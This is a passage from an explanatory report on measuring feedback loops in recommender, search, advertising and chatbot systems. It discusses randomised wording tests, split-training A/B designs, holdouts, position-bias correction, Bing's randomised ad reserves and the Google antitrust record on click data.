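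Squared error is also a poor measure of harm to people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a lender would have to assign interest rates partly at random to learn how they affect repayment, and that regulation currently prevents this. They add that companies may avoid noise out of concern for users' welfare or because it makes predictions less valuable to customers. An auditor could limit the noise to low-stakes decisions, but the results might not apply to higher-stakes ones.

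### Randomising words and phrases

Engineers can randomise one feature of a chatbot's answer, such as an opening phrase or a choice between two synonyms, just as they can add a small random amount to a numeric output. An auditor can then check whether that feature becomes more common in what users write, and later in the next model's answers.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether random changes to a chatbot's wording affect how its users speak. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used randomly assigned synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants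 noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's word choice. But the experiment was a single session, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts, and nobody trained a new model on what the participants said.

Yakura and colleagues' study of podcasts suggests the effect can reverse. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve", which early ChatGPT models used unusually often, rose to about 44 per cent above its expected level and later fell below it. The fall coincided with growing public awareness that chatbots overused the word, and with the release of a new model. An auditor should therefore choose words that people are unlikely to associate with chatbots.

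Broad measures of style may not detect this kind of copying. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that, in a later conversation, people reused whole phrases an AI coach had recommended. It found little evidence that their responses became more alike overall, so an auditor who measured only the variety of users' messages could have missed the copying.

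Companies already run randomised tests on live chatbots, but these tests generally compare whole models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers randomly assign users to the current model or an updated one, and track features such as emojis and formulaic responses. Since the two versions can differ in many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of one phrase.

Small random changes to wording don't have to make answers worse. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested Google's SynthID-Text watermark in a live experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users' feedback indicated that quality stayed the same. However, a watermark is a poor way to test whether users pick up a model's phrases, because it favours different words in different places.

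No published study appears to have followed a randomised phrase from a live chatbot, through users' own writing, and into the next model. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) proposes such a path from models' wording to people's, but finds that existing studies support only some of the steps. Sander and colleagues' work on watermarks examines the step from text to the next model, but their training text came directly from a model rather than through users.

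A company could test the whole path by treating each pair of synonyms as one case. Engineers might choose 200 pairs, toss a coin to decide which word the chatbot should favour in each, and check after retraining whether the new model has moved towards the favoured words. This would work even with a single retrained model, because its word choice can shift separately in each pair.

If the engineers shifted each preference by 0.5 in log-odds, and other causes typically moved it by 0.3, the standard error would be 0.3/(0.5 × √200), or about 0.04. The test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a β of 0.12. This assumes that the pairs don't affect one another, so the engineers should avoid words that tend to appear together. They would also have to keep the old model's answers out of the training data, or the favoured words could return even if no user had adopted them.

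## Holding out users and splitting the training data

Retraining gives every item a new score from the same new model, so adding random noise to single items mostly fails to measure the effects of retraining. To measure them, an auditor has to compare models trained on data from different groups of users. Companies already compare models in A/B tests, which randomly assign some users to a new version and leave the rest with the current one. But the way companies usually train models during these tests hides much of what an auditor wants to measure.

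### How a shared log contaminates both groups

In an ordinary A/B test, both groups' clicks go into one log, and engineers retrain both versions on it. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a platform that ranks videos by combining predictions of whether a user will finish a video and how long they will watch it. The new version gives more weight to watch time, so its users see more long videos. The shared log then contains more long videos, so retraining on it changes the predictions, and therefore the recommendations, for both groups. The comparison group therefore no longer shows what would have happened without the new version.

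In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They argue that an A/B test should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm but suppress the loop between the two algorithms.

They found signs of this bias on a recommender with millions of users. The company had promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher where users' interests overlapped more with those of users in countries that had it. This suggests that clicks from the countries with the promotion had trained the recommender to show recent content elsewhere. This is only a correlation, though, and countries with similar tastes may also respond alike to outside events.

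Brennan and colleagues simulated tests in which pairs of recommendation algorithms shared their data while 100 users chose among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the tests exaggerated the rate at which users took up items by nearly a factor of ten, often because one algorithm benefited from data the other had gathered by recommending unfamiliar items.

A shared log can even make the worse algorithm win a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies a "greedy" algorithm that always picks the option with the best record so far. On its own, it can settle on a poor option and never find a better one. In a test with shared data, the other algorithm gets worse results while it tries uncertain options, and the greedy one benefits from what those trials show. If the worse algorithm's fault is instead that it explores too much, the test still ranks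 the two correctly.

Li and colleagues suggest a check for companies that are gradually expanding a test. If giving more traffic to the apparent winner makes overall performance worse, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. Their proofs concern simplified algorithms, so the check is only a warning sign for a real recommender.

New versions can also look worse than they are. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) reports that tests often favour the existing model because most of the data come from its users. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a related problem, in which two models share a log but one uses a feature that the other lacks. The second model learns incorrectly from the logged clicks and keeps making poor recommendations. Giving each model its own log solves this but leaves each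 with less data.

### Giving each group its own model

A split-training experiment works like this:

1. Engineers randomly divide users into two groups of equal size and give each group a copy of the same model.
2. They make one change for one group, such as ranking long videos higher.
3. They keep separate logs for the two groups.
4. They retrain each copy on the same schedule, using only its own group's log.
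5. The auditor compares the groups after each retraining.

The groups also need separate versions of any feature that depends on users' behaviour. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that models can affect each other through shared features as well as shared training data. If both copies use a video's overall click-through rate, for instance, clicks from one group will still affect recommendations in the other.

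To find out how much retraining contributes, engineers can run a second pair of groups with the same change but a shared log. They should train the second pair on a random half of that log, so all four models have the same amount of data. Suppose users watched 100 minutes a week before the test, and the results are as follows (all numbers are invented).

| Training data | Minutes without the change | Minutes with the change | Gain |
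|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 101.5 | 103.5 | 2% |
| Separate logs | 100 | 105 | 5% |

With a shared log, both models learn from the same mixture of users. Learning from the change adds 1.5 minutes in each group, so the comparison measures only the change's direct effect of 2 minutes. With separate logs, one model learns entirely from users who experienced the change, and retraining adds another 3 minutes. The company should expect a gain of about 5 per cent if it launches the change to everyone, and an ordinary A/B test would have missed more than half of that gain.

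These numbers also give the feedback slope, β. If the loop is linear and has settled, the final gain is the direct effect divided by 1 − β. Since 2/(1 − β) = 5, β is 0.6 per retraining.

The extra 3 minutes show that users' behaviour affected the next model, but not whether this was harmful. The model may have learned which long videos people enjoy. If the gain had been smaller with separate logs, the change might have depended on data from the other group, or retraining might have counteracted it.

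### Waiting for enough retrainings

With a β of 0.6, the gain in the separate-log groups would be 2 per cent before the first retraining, then 3.2, 3.9, 4.4 and 4.6 per cent after the first four retrainings. It therefore takes four retrainings to reach 90 per cent of the final gain, or four months if the company retrains monthly.

An auditor can estimate the slope β as early as the first retraining. That retraining adds 1.2 points to a direct effect of 2, so β is 0.6. A second retraining should add about 0.7 points. If it adds much more or less, the loop may not be linear, or something else may have changed.

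Data logged before the experiment can delay its effect on the model. If each monthly training run uses the past three months of logs, only a third of the data in the first run will come from the experiment. The auditor could easily mistake this slow start for a weak feedback loop. Engineers can avoid the problem by training only on data collected after the experiment starts, but this leaves them with even less data.

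### What separate data cost

Si simulated a video platform with 1.28 million users and repeated each test 100 times. The table shows the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. "Spread" is the standard deviation across the 100 repeats.

| Training during the test | Average error, half of users get the change | Spread | Average error, a fifth get it | Spread |
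|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Separate logs | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted log | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When the groups were the same size, separate logs removed most of the average error but made individual tests much less reliable. When the groups were unequal, separate logs didn't reduce the average error. The smaller group's model had only a fifth of the data, so the comparison partly measured the effect of having less data.

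Brennan and colleagues explain that training on less data usually makes both models worse, and that the losses cancel only if they are equal. They describe a remedy, which is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out. For example, a company willing to give a change to 10 per cent of its users could compare them with another 10 per cent and exclude the remaining 80 per cent.

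Ordinary significance tests also don't account for this spread. With separate logs, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.1 points, but the results actually varied by 1.5. When Si gave both groups the same algorithm, so that the true effect was zero, about 5 per cent of tests should have found a significant difference. With separate logs, 94 per cent did for the share of short videos, 65 per cent for watching time and 60 per cent for finishing rates.

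The usual formula treats users as independent, but everyone in a group shares one model. If that model learns something odd, the whole group is affected, and averaging over more users doesn't remove the error. The auditor should therefore use several pairs of models and treat each pair as one observation. Ten pairs as variable as Si's would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, but dividing the same users among ten pairs would give each model less data and probably make it more variable. It also helps to run the pairs without any change first, to see how far the two models in each pair drift apart by chance.

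Si's own solution, the weighted log in the table, keeps all the data. A separate model estimates how likely each record was to come from each group, and each group's model is then trained with more weight on the records more likely to have come from that group. This worked well in the simulation, but Brennan and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested several approaches in a live system that bids for advertising space. A reference model first handled all the traffic for two days and learned only from its own results. For the next two days, it shared the traffic with an older model, so the log contained results from both. The researchers then trained new versions on different parts of that log and compared them with the reference model for three days.

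The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency. The cost was 9.73 for a version trained on the whole mixed log and 10.74 for one trained only on the new model's own records, so separating the logs hardly helped. A third version, which kept the older model's records only where the new model would have bid at least as much, came much closer to the reference at 20.02.

This is weak evidence against separate logs. The test covered one advertiser on one exchange, and the 95 per cent intervals were wide (13 to 32 for the reference model and 7 to 17 for separate logs). The reference model had also trained on different days and on about twice as much of its own traffic. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, a model trained on separate logs was 8.2 times closer to the reference than one trained on a shared log. It came closer still when its training data also included the roughly one-fifth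 of the other model's records where both models would have chosen the same ad.

### Dividing countries or items

Companies can also keep groups apart by assigning whole countries to each one. Users with similar interests then mostly stay in the same group, and most of what a model learns from one group has little effect on the other. Another method is to divide the items, so that each group sees only its own set of videos. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 5 per cent of users might explore 5 per cent of the items. If the same users explored the entire catalogue, their clicks would be spread too thinly to change much.

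All of these designs reduced symbiosis bias in Brennan and colleagues' simulations. Dividing both users and items reduced it most at the setting they report in most detail, and dividing users into clusters reduced it least. But the other designs sometimes introduced a new error from smaller datasets, and clusters didn't. An auditor studying a product with strong national markets may reasonably prefer to divide users by country, despite the small number of countries.

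Engineers could also give everyone one version and then switch everyone to the other. Li and colleagues warn that the first version's effects can carry over. A user may see a product recommended by the first version and buy it while the second is running. This problem is worse for a retraining loop, because a model trained during one period keeps what it learned into the next.

### Separating changes in users from changes in the model

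A split-training experiment can end with two groups that differ in both their models and their habits. To separate the effects of the two, engineers can switch off the original change and give each model to a random half of each group. In the invented example, if retraining caused the extra 3 minutes, the model trained on the changed group's behaviour should produce about 3 more minutes of viewing than the other model in either group.

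If the difference stays with the users whichever model they get, their habits may have changed. The model may also be responding to their different viewing histories (the feature path), which engineers can check by temporarily giving it the histories that users had before the test.

Google developed a way to measure changes in users while an experiment is still running. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether showing people more or worse search ads makes them less likely to click on ads later. They call this effect ads blindness and its opposite ads sightedness.

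Watching click rates during a long A/B test doesn't isolate the slow change in users, because the treatment's immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and these variations can be larger. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore showed both groups identical ads before the test, to check that the groups were alike, and again after it. Any difference afterwards came from what the groups had seen during the test.

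This gave reliable results, but only once the treatment had ended, which could take months. To get results sooner, they compared two sets of browser cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. One set received the treatment every day. The other was a new random sample each day, drawn from a large pool that normally received the ordinary ads, and it received the treatment for that day only. Both sets therefore saw the same kind of ads on any given day, but only the first had weeks of experience with them.

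For example, if the experienced group clicked on ads on 9.5 per cent of pages and the newly exposed group on 10 per cent, past exposure would have reduced clicking by 5 per cent. Because both groups use the same system on the same day, seasonal changes and general updates to the ad model mostly cancel out.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, rising or falling with the quality of the ads they had seen. The movements roughly followed exponential curves with the same learning rate:

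change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

If half of the final change took 30 days, for example, three-quarters would take 60 days and seven-eighths would take 90. A week-long test would show only about 15 per cent of the final change. Their studies usually lasted about three months.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a conference paper, attributes ad blindness and sightedness to the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50 per cent over two years. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an essay on Gwern.net, quotes the paper's account of one step in this reduction. Google introduced this step to 10 per cent of traffic each week for ten weeks. Click rates rose at once compared with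 a holdout, and kept climbing as people became more willing to click.

The essay also notes that the paper doesn't separately report how many people stopped using the service. If the people most annoyed by ads leave first, the remaining users will look more willing to click on ads than the original group.

Google's experiments provide strong evidence that what people see affects how they behave later, which is one link in a feedback loop. They don't measure how the changed clicks affected the next ad model. An auditor could test this second link by training one model on the experienced group's clicks and another on the newly exposed group's, then running both on the same inputs.

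### Keeping a small random sample

A company can show randomly chosen items on a small share of pages and keep the resulting clicks as a reference set. Auditors can use this set, like the independent house valuations described earlier, to check whether a model is really becoming more accurate.

*Causality in machine learning* (Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues) describes how to collect such a sample for a newspaper's recommended stories. The newspaper could randomly withhold some of its usual recommendations. This measures how much recommending a story increases its readership, but only for the kinds of stories the system already recommends. If the system never recommends reports on the local chamber of commerce, the newspaper will never find out if the system's predictions for them are wrong.

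Recommending completely random stories would fill this gap, but readers who see several dull ones may stop looking at the recommendations. Adding noise to the stories' scores produces more realistic pages but makes it harder to tell which change caused which reaction. Muralidharan and colleagues often used the simpler random choices and checked them against the more realistic kind, and in their case the two gave similar answers.

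A random sample is usually too small to train a model on. If a newspaper with 2,000 stories shows one chosen at random on 1 per cent of a million page views, each story will appear about five times in the sample. Giving the random data extra weight in training doesn't help much, since it reduces the influence of the other 99 per cent. The sample is more useful for checking models and for estimating a few specific effects, such as how much a prominent position raises clicks.

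The harm to users can be small. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a recommender that used 6 per cent of traffic to explore a tenth of its new videos, and reports a loss of only 0.05 per cent in overall engagement. That system used an algorithm to choose what to explore, so purely random choices could reduce engagement more.

A random sample also doesn't remove the effects of past recommendations on users. Someone who has watched cooking videos for a year because the system kept suggesting them may still click on one that appears at random. To see what people would have chosen without that history, the auditor needs users who don't have it.

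### Long-running holdouts

Some companies maintain holdouts for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that Facebook uses one to measure the cumulative effect of its experiments. In 2013, Facebook began withholding ads from 0.5 per cent of its users.

Adding up the results of short tests can mislead because changes interact. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* gives an example in which the separate results for two features sum to a 4 per cent gain, but the features together add only 1.5 per cent. A long holdout measures the combined effect directly.

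The choice of measure matters as much as the length of the test. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, points out that worse search results lead people to search more at first, because they haven't found what they wanted. Later, more of them give up on the search engine. A short test that counted searches would make the worse version look better.

Auditors should also know which model the held-out users get. If that model trains on everyone's data, it will learn from the behaviour that the holdout is meant to exclude. Engineers can freeze it, but after a year it will have no data on new videos or recent events, so a gap between the groups could reflect the model's age. Training it only on the holdout's data keeps it current, but a group of 0.5 per cent may not provide enough. A company could compare a frozen model with a separately trained one in two smaller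 holdouts to see how much the model's age matters.

If a new system raises revenue by 5 per cent, holding out 1 per cent of users costs about 0.05 per cent of revenue. The held-out users may also miss improvements for years without knowing it, which Spotify raises as a question of fairness. A company can limit this by replacing the group every few months, but each new member will already have been influenced by the main system. Features that protect users' safety are better given to everyone, including the held-out group.

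### When the groups mix

People in a holdout can still be exposed to the system through a second device, something a friend shares, or a colleague who has access. This usually makes the groups more alike. If held-out users receive a fifth of the normal exposure and the effect is proportional to exposure, a true difference of 5 per cent will appear as 4 per cent.

Simple arithmetic can't always correct for people who cross between groups, because those people may be unusual. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* found that some people in an advertising experiment had cookies in both groups, and that these people were more engaged and spent more. Deleted cookies cause a similar problem in Google's design, since a person who has seen the treatment for weeks can return and appear to be new. Assigning accounts rather than cookies to groups helps, as long as people sign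 in to the same account on all their devices.

When users are in contact with one another, auditors need to assign units larger than individuals, such as households, workplaces or countries. Li and colleagues report that in the test of recently published content, the company assigned whole countries, partly to limit friends' influence on one another. For a chatbot used at work, it makes sense to assign entire companies, because employees share documents and prompts.

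Another option is to switch a feature on and off for everyone at random times. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* did this for ads on Gwern.net in two-day blocks over 288 days in 2017, because readers put off by ads might also share fewer links. It estimated that the ads reduced total traffic by 9.7 per cent. But the randomisation used the date in each visitor's browser, so visitors in other time zones saw ads on days meant to be ad-free. The number of ads shown on those days fell only to about a tenth of normal, so the analysis had to use the number actually shown.

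An auditor can detect this kind of leakage from exposure records. They can also compare held-out users who have many contacts in the exposed group with those who have few, much as Brennan and colleagues compared countries. If behaviour has shifted more among users with many exposed contacts, the holdout is probably contaminated, and the difference between the exposed and held-out groups is likely to understate the effect.

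## Audits of search and advertising systems

People click more on results near the top of a search page, partly because many never look further down. Researchers call this effect of position on clicks "position bias". If engineers use those clicks as relevance labels for the ranking model, the top results will seem more relevant and stay at the top. This feedback loop can continue even if every user clicks sensibly, because users can't click on results they haven't seen.

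### Correcting clicks for position

The usual correction is to divide a result's clicks by the probability that a user saw it. Suppose a search engine shows result A first and result B fifth in 1,000 searches.

| | A, in first place | B, in fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 900 | 300 |
| People who click on it | 180 | 90 |
| Raw click rate | 18% | 9% |
| Clicks divided by probability of being seen | 180/0.9 = 200 | 90/0.3 = 300 |
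| Corrected click rate | 20% | 30% |

A gets twice as many clicks as B, but people who see B are more likely to click on it. A model trained on the corrected rates would move B above A.

*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) describes this method, inverse propensity weighting, as one of two main approaches. The other, modeling how people read down the page, often requires many observations of the same result for the same search, so it works less well for rare searches.

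The correction depends on accurate estimates of how likely people are to see each result. If engineers retrain on the latest clicks alone and believe that 60 per cent of people see the fifth result, when only 30 per cent do, B's corrected rate is 15 per cent and A stays on top. If B had started on top, it would have stayed there, because A's corrected rate from fifth place would have been only 10 per cent. The feedback loop therefore persists despite the correction, because the starting order still determines which result stays on top.

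If the engineers instead believe that 10 per cent of people see the fifth result, B's corrected rate is 90 per cent and it moves to the top. A is now fifth and gets a corrected rate of 60 per cent, compared with B's 30 per cent, so the two swap back at the next retraining. They will keep swapping as long as the engineers use the wrong probability.

Engineers can swap results at random to estimate how likely people are to see a result in each position. If the same results get three times as many clicks in first place as in fifth, people are probably about three times as likely to see them there, and ranking requires only this ratio. But the ratio varies between searches. An average would be wrong both for someone looking for a particular company's website, who may look only at the first result, and for someone comparing hotels, who may read the whole page.

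A different problem arises when the probability of showing a result is near zero. If one person in 1,000 sees a result, each click on it counts as 1,000 clicks. If 30 per cent of the people who see it would click, there is about a 74 per cent chance that nobody clicks in 1,000 searches, which gives a corrected rate of zero. Otherwise, the corrected rate is at least 100 per cent. Engineers can make the estimate steadier by counting each click as no more than, say, ten, but the average estimate then falls from 30 per cent to 0.3 per cent and the result stays low in the ranking. If the probability is exactly zero, the correction can't be used because there are no clicks.

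### Bing's advertising system

In search advertising, advertisers react to the model as well as users. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) studies how to predict the effects of changes to the system that places ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For each ad, a model estimates the probability of a click, and the system multiplies this by the advertiser's bid to get a score. Ads with high scores can appear above the search results, in the "mainline", if they pass a minimum score called the reserve. Other ads may appear in the less noticeable sidebar.

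Bottou and colleagues drew a causal graph of a single page. The user's intention leads to a query, which determines the eligible ads and their bids. The model's scores and the bids determine which ads appear and at what prices. The ads shown and the user's intention determine the clicks, and the clicks and prices determine the revenue. The graph has no direct arrow from the scores to the clicks, because users see the ads but not the scores.

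This graph has no cycle, so Bottou and colleagues represent feedback by joining many copies of it. The ads and clicks on one page then affect the same person's intention on the next. Advertisers also adjust their bids after seeing the results of earlier bids, and clicks become training data for later models. All three effects are too slow to see on one page. Most of the paper therefore assumes that pages don't affect one another. It recommends tracking substitutes for the missing reactions, such as human ratings of the ads' relevance.

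#### A misleading comparison

Bottou and colleagues use three hours of Bing's logs to show how easily ordinary records can mislead. They asked whether a strong ad at the top of the page affects clicks on the ad below it. They took 2,000 pages where the top ad's predicted chance of a click was below 15 per cent, and 2,000 where it was at least 15 per cent. The table shows the click rate of the second ad.

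| Pages compared | Weak top ad | Strong top ad |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Pages where the model rated the second ad low | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Pages where the model rated the second ad high | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Overall, people clicked the second ad more often when it appeared below a strong ad, but they clicked it less often when the comparison was limited to second ads with similar ratings. The likely reason for this difference is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad. About a quarter of the pages with a strong top ad also had a highly rated second ad, compared with 9 per cent of the other pages.

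Splitting the pages by rating doesn't settle the question, because other differences between searches may remain. The samples are also so small that chance could explain any of the three gaps. An auditor who found a similar pattern in a company's logs would have a reason to run an experiment, but no estimate of the effect.

Even a correct estimate would not show how the system would respond to it. If engineers used it to make the click model more accurate, the model would predict fewer clicks on second ads in commercial searches. More of those ads would then fall below the reserve and move to the sidebar, and Bing would probably lose clicks and money despite having a more accurate model.

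### Estimates from randomised scores

Bing then randomized the mainline reserves in its live system. For each page, the software multiplied them all by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 per cent of cases. Bottou and colleagues collected 22 million pages this way over five weeks.

They could then estimate the effects of settings that Bing had never used, by giving more weight to pages whose random reserves would be more common under the new setting. In a simplified example, suppose the software uses a low reserve on a random half of pages, which average 0.30 ad clicks, and a high reserve on the rest, which average 0.20. To estimate the effect of a low reserve on 80 per cent of pages, an auditor weights each low-reserve page by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each high-reserve page by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The weighted average is 0.28 clicks a page.

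Bottou and colleagues checked the method with a separate test that lowered reserves by about 18 per cent. The measured ad counts, clicks and revenue closely matched the estimates. Compared with the ordinary system, the randomness slightly increased the number of mainline ads and had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

As with position bias, the weights become very large when the logs contain few examples of the proposed setting. Bottou and colleagues discard pages with weights above a limit and calculate how much this could change the estimate. If such pages would make up 5 per cent of traffic under the new setting, and no page can get more than two clicks, the estimate is too low by at most 0.1 clicks a page, apart from sampling error. Collecting more pages reduces the sampling error, but only wider randomisation can supply enough examples of the cases that the logs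 hardly cover.

The causal graph also helps keep the weights small. Users react to the ads and not to the reserve used to select them, so pages with the same ads can be treated alike when estimating clicks, even if their reserves differ. If 22 per cent of the original random draws would have produced the ads a user saw, and 34 per cent of draws under the new setting would produce them, that page gets a weight of 34/22, or about 1.5. This let Bottou and colleagues make accurate estimates for a much wider range of reserves from the same data.

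These are strong results for immediate effects, but the experiment's design prevented it from detecting any slow ones, such as people gradually learning to ignore ads when they see more of them. Bing randomised each page view regardless of the user, so a regular user saw a mixture of high and low reserves.

### Slow reactions by users and advertisers

Bottou and colleagues study slow reactions with a method borrowed from physics. They assume that the company changes its system slowly enough for everyone to adjust, and ask how a small change would shift the equilibrium.

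They work this out for advertisers. An advertiser who has found the best bid can't gain by raising or lowering it slightly, so the value of the extra clicks from a slightly higher bid must equal their extra cost:

value of a click = extra cost ÷ extra clicks

For example, if a slightly higher bid would bring 20 more clicks and cost $30 more, a click must be worth $1.50 to that advertiser. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the condition from which it is derived gives the version above.)

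Measuring the extra clicks and costs requires randomisation. Bing can't randomise the bids, because advertisers expect prices based on the bids they made. But an ad's score is its bid multiplied by an estimated click probability, so randomising the estimate has the same effect on the ads as randomising the bid. Bing can therefore charge advertisers according to their real bids and still learn what different bids would have done.

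With these values, an auditor can calculate how each advertiser would adjust its bid after a small change to the scoring, and add the consequences:

total effect = direct effect + sum of (change in each bid × effect of that bid)

If a change would raise revenue by 2 per cent at current bids, but advertisers' new bids would then lower it by 1.5 per cent, the company should expect a gain of only about 0.5 per cent.

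Bottou and colleagues don't report a measured result from this analysis. The method leaves out advertisers whose ads rarely appear, and it gives only a minimum value for those who bid extremely high to win every auction. It assumes that other advertisers know what their bids achieve and choose those bids well. Bottou and colleagues think the same approach could include users, but they leave the necessary experiments to future work. Google's long-term ad experiments later measured how users change, but not how those changes affected the next model.

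### What the Google search case established

Search companies rarely publish how they use clicks, but a US antitrust case against Google put some of the details on record. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September set out remedies after the court had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly. It describes three systems that use search logs:

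| System | What it does | Data from users |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Collects clicks on web results into what one witness called "just a giant table" | 13 months of searches and clicks |
| Glue | Extends Navboost to the other features on the page, such as maps and images | Queries, locations, devices, results shown, clicks, hovers and time on the page |
| RankEmbed | Finds relevant pages even if they lack some of the words in the query | An undisclosed percentage of 70 days of search logs, along with scores from human raters |

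This is good evidence that several parts of the feedback loop exist at Google. The search engine shows results, records what people do with them, and uses those records in ranking. According to one internal document, learning from user feedback was "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years". The court also found that Google uses such data to decide which websites to visit and how often, so clicks can affect which pages are available to rank.

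Another Google document describes a click as a sign that a human believed that result was the most relevant. An auditor can't take this literally because of position bias. The case doesn't show how well Google corrects for that bias, since the court was concerned with a different cycle, in which more users provide more data, which improves the results and attracts more users. That cycle could exist even if Google corrected for position bias perfectly.

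If Navboost gives all 13 months of its data equal weight, a one-month experiment will replace only about a thirteenth of that data, so a short test could easily miss a feedback loop. The volume of data is a poor guide to its influence. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models, and got better results. Results for rare searches may be hardest to correct, because each search has so few clicks. Rare searches make up about a third of Google's searches and 90 per cent of its distinct queries.

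The evidence on generative AI is more limited. Google doesn't use click and query data to pre-train its basic Gemini models. It does use "Search data" to train a model that helps write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear on many results pages. The plaintiffs didn't establish what kind of data this was, how much Google used or how much it mattered. An auditor should treat this use of Search data as a possible retraining path.

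#### Sharing the click data

The court ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice, up to a limit to be set later. Google doesn't have to hand over the models, the ranking signals or the human raters' scores. The court's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December with the final judgment, explained that competitors must show every year that they still qualify.

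The remedy could help competitors more than auditors. Before sharing the data, Google must protect users' privacy, for example by adding noise or removing rare queries. When it shared data earlier under European law, its privacy filters removed 99 per cent of queries. The shared data may therefore omit many of the rare searches for which position bias is hardest to correct.

Sharing click data can also spread Google's rankings to its competitors. People clicked on results shown in the order Google chose, so a competitor that trains on the clicks without correcting for that order will learn some of it. Google argued that competitors could use the data to mimic its rankings. The court thought this concern overstated, partly because competitors wouldn't get the signals or technology behind the rankings. But even partial copying would make two search engines' results less independent, and an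 auditor who compared them might mistake their agreement for evidence of quality.

The court refused to order Google to share advertising data, because the proposal was too broad and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it would increase competition. It found that Google uses clicks to judge the quality of ads and choose more relevant ones. It also found that Google had raised ad prices in steps, often of 5 to 15 per cent, so that advertisers would blame ordinary fluctuations in the auctions. Advertisers noticed prices were rising but didn't realise Google was responsible. An outside auditor with only price records would probably have had the same difficulty.

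### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders who can't randomise the results Google sends can still change the page, without Google's help, after it reaches a volunteer's browser. For instance, a browser extension could swap the first two results in randomly chosen searches and record the clicks. This would measure how the arrangement of the page affects what people click on.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to study AI Overviews among 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome, following them for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many of them dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

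| Searches | Clicks per search with overviews left in place | Clicks per search with overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The clicks in the table are visits to outside websites from unpaid results. Overviews reduced these clicks by about 38 per cent when they appeared. The share of searches without any such click was 72 per cent with overviews and 54 per cent without. In a later version of the analysis, Agarwal (2026) put the fall at 39.8 per cent. Clicks on ads and the number of searches didn't change measurably.

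Random assignment makes this strong evidence that overviews reduce clicks. The small difference between the groups in searches without an overview was not statistically significant, which suggests that the groups were otherwise alike. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have changed their behaviour because they knew what the extension was doing. The comparison between overviews placed high and low on the page is weaker evidence, because Google chose the positions and may have placed overviews lower for some kinds of search than for others.

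An extension of this kind measures how the results page affects users' clicks. It can't measure how those clicks affect Google's models, because it has too few users. The two main groups made 70,132 searches in total, while Google handles billions a day, so even if their altered clicks entered Google's logs, any effect on later rankings would be far too small to detect.

### AI answers and the click log

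Other evidence suggests that AI answers reduce clicks. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 per cent of visits.

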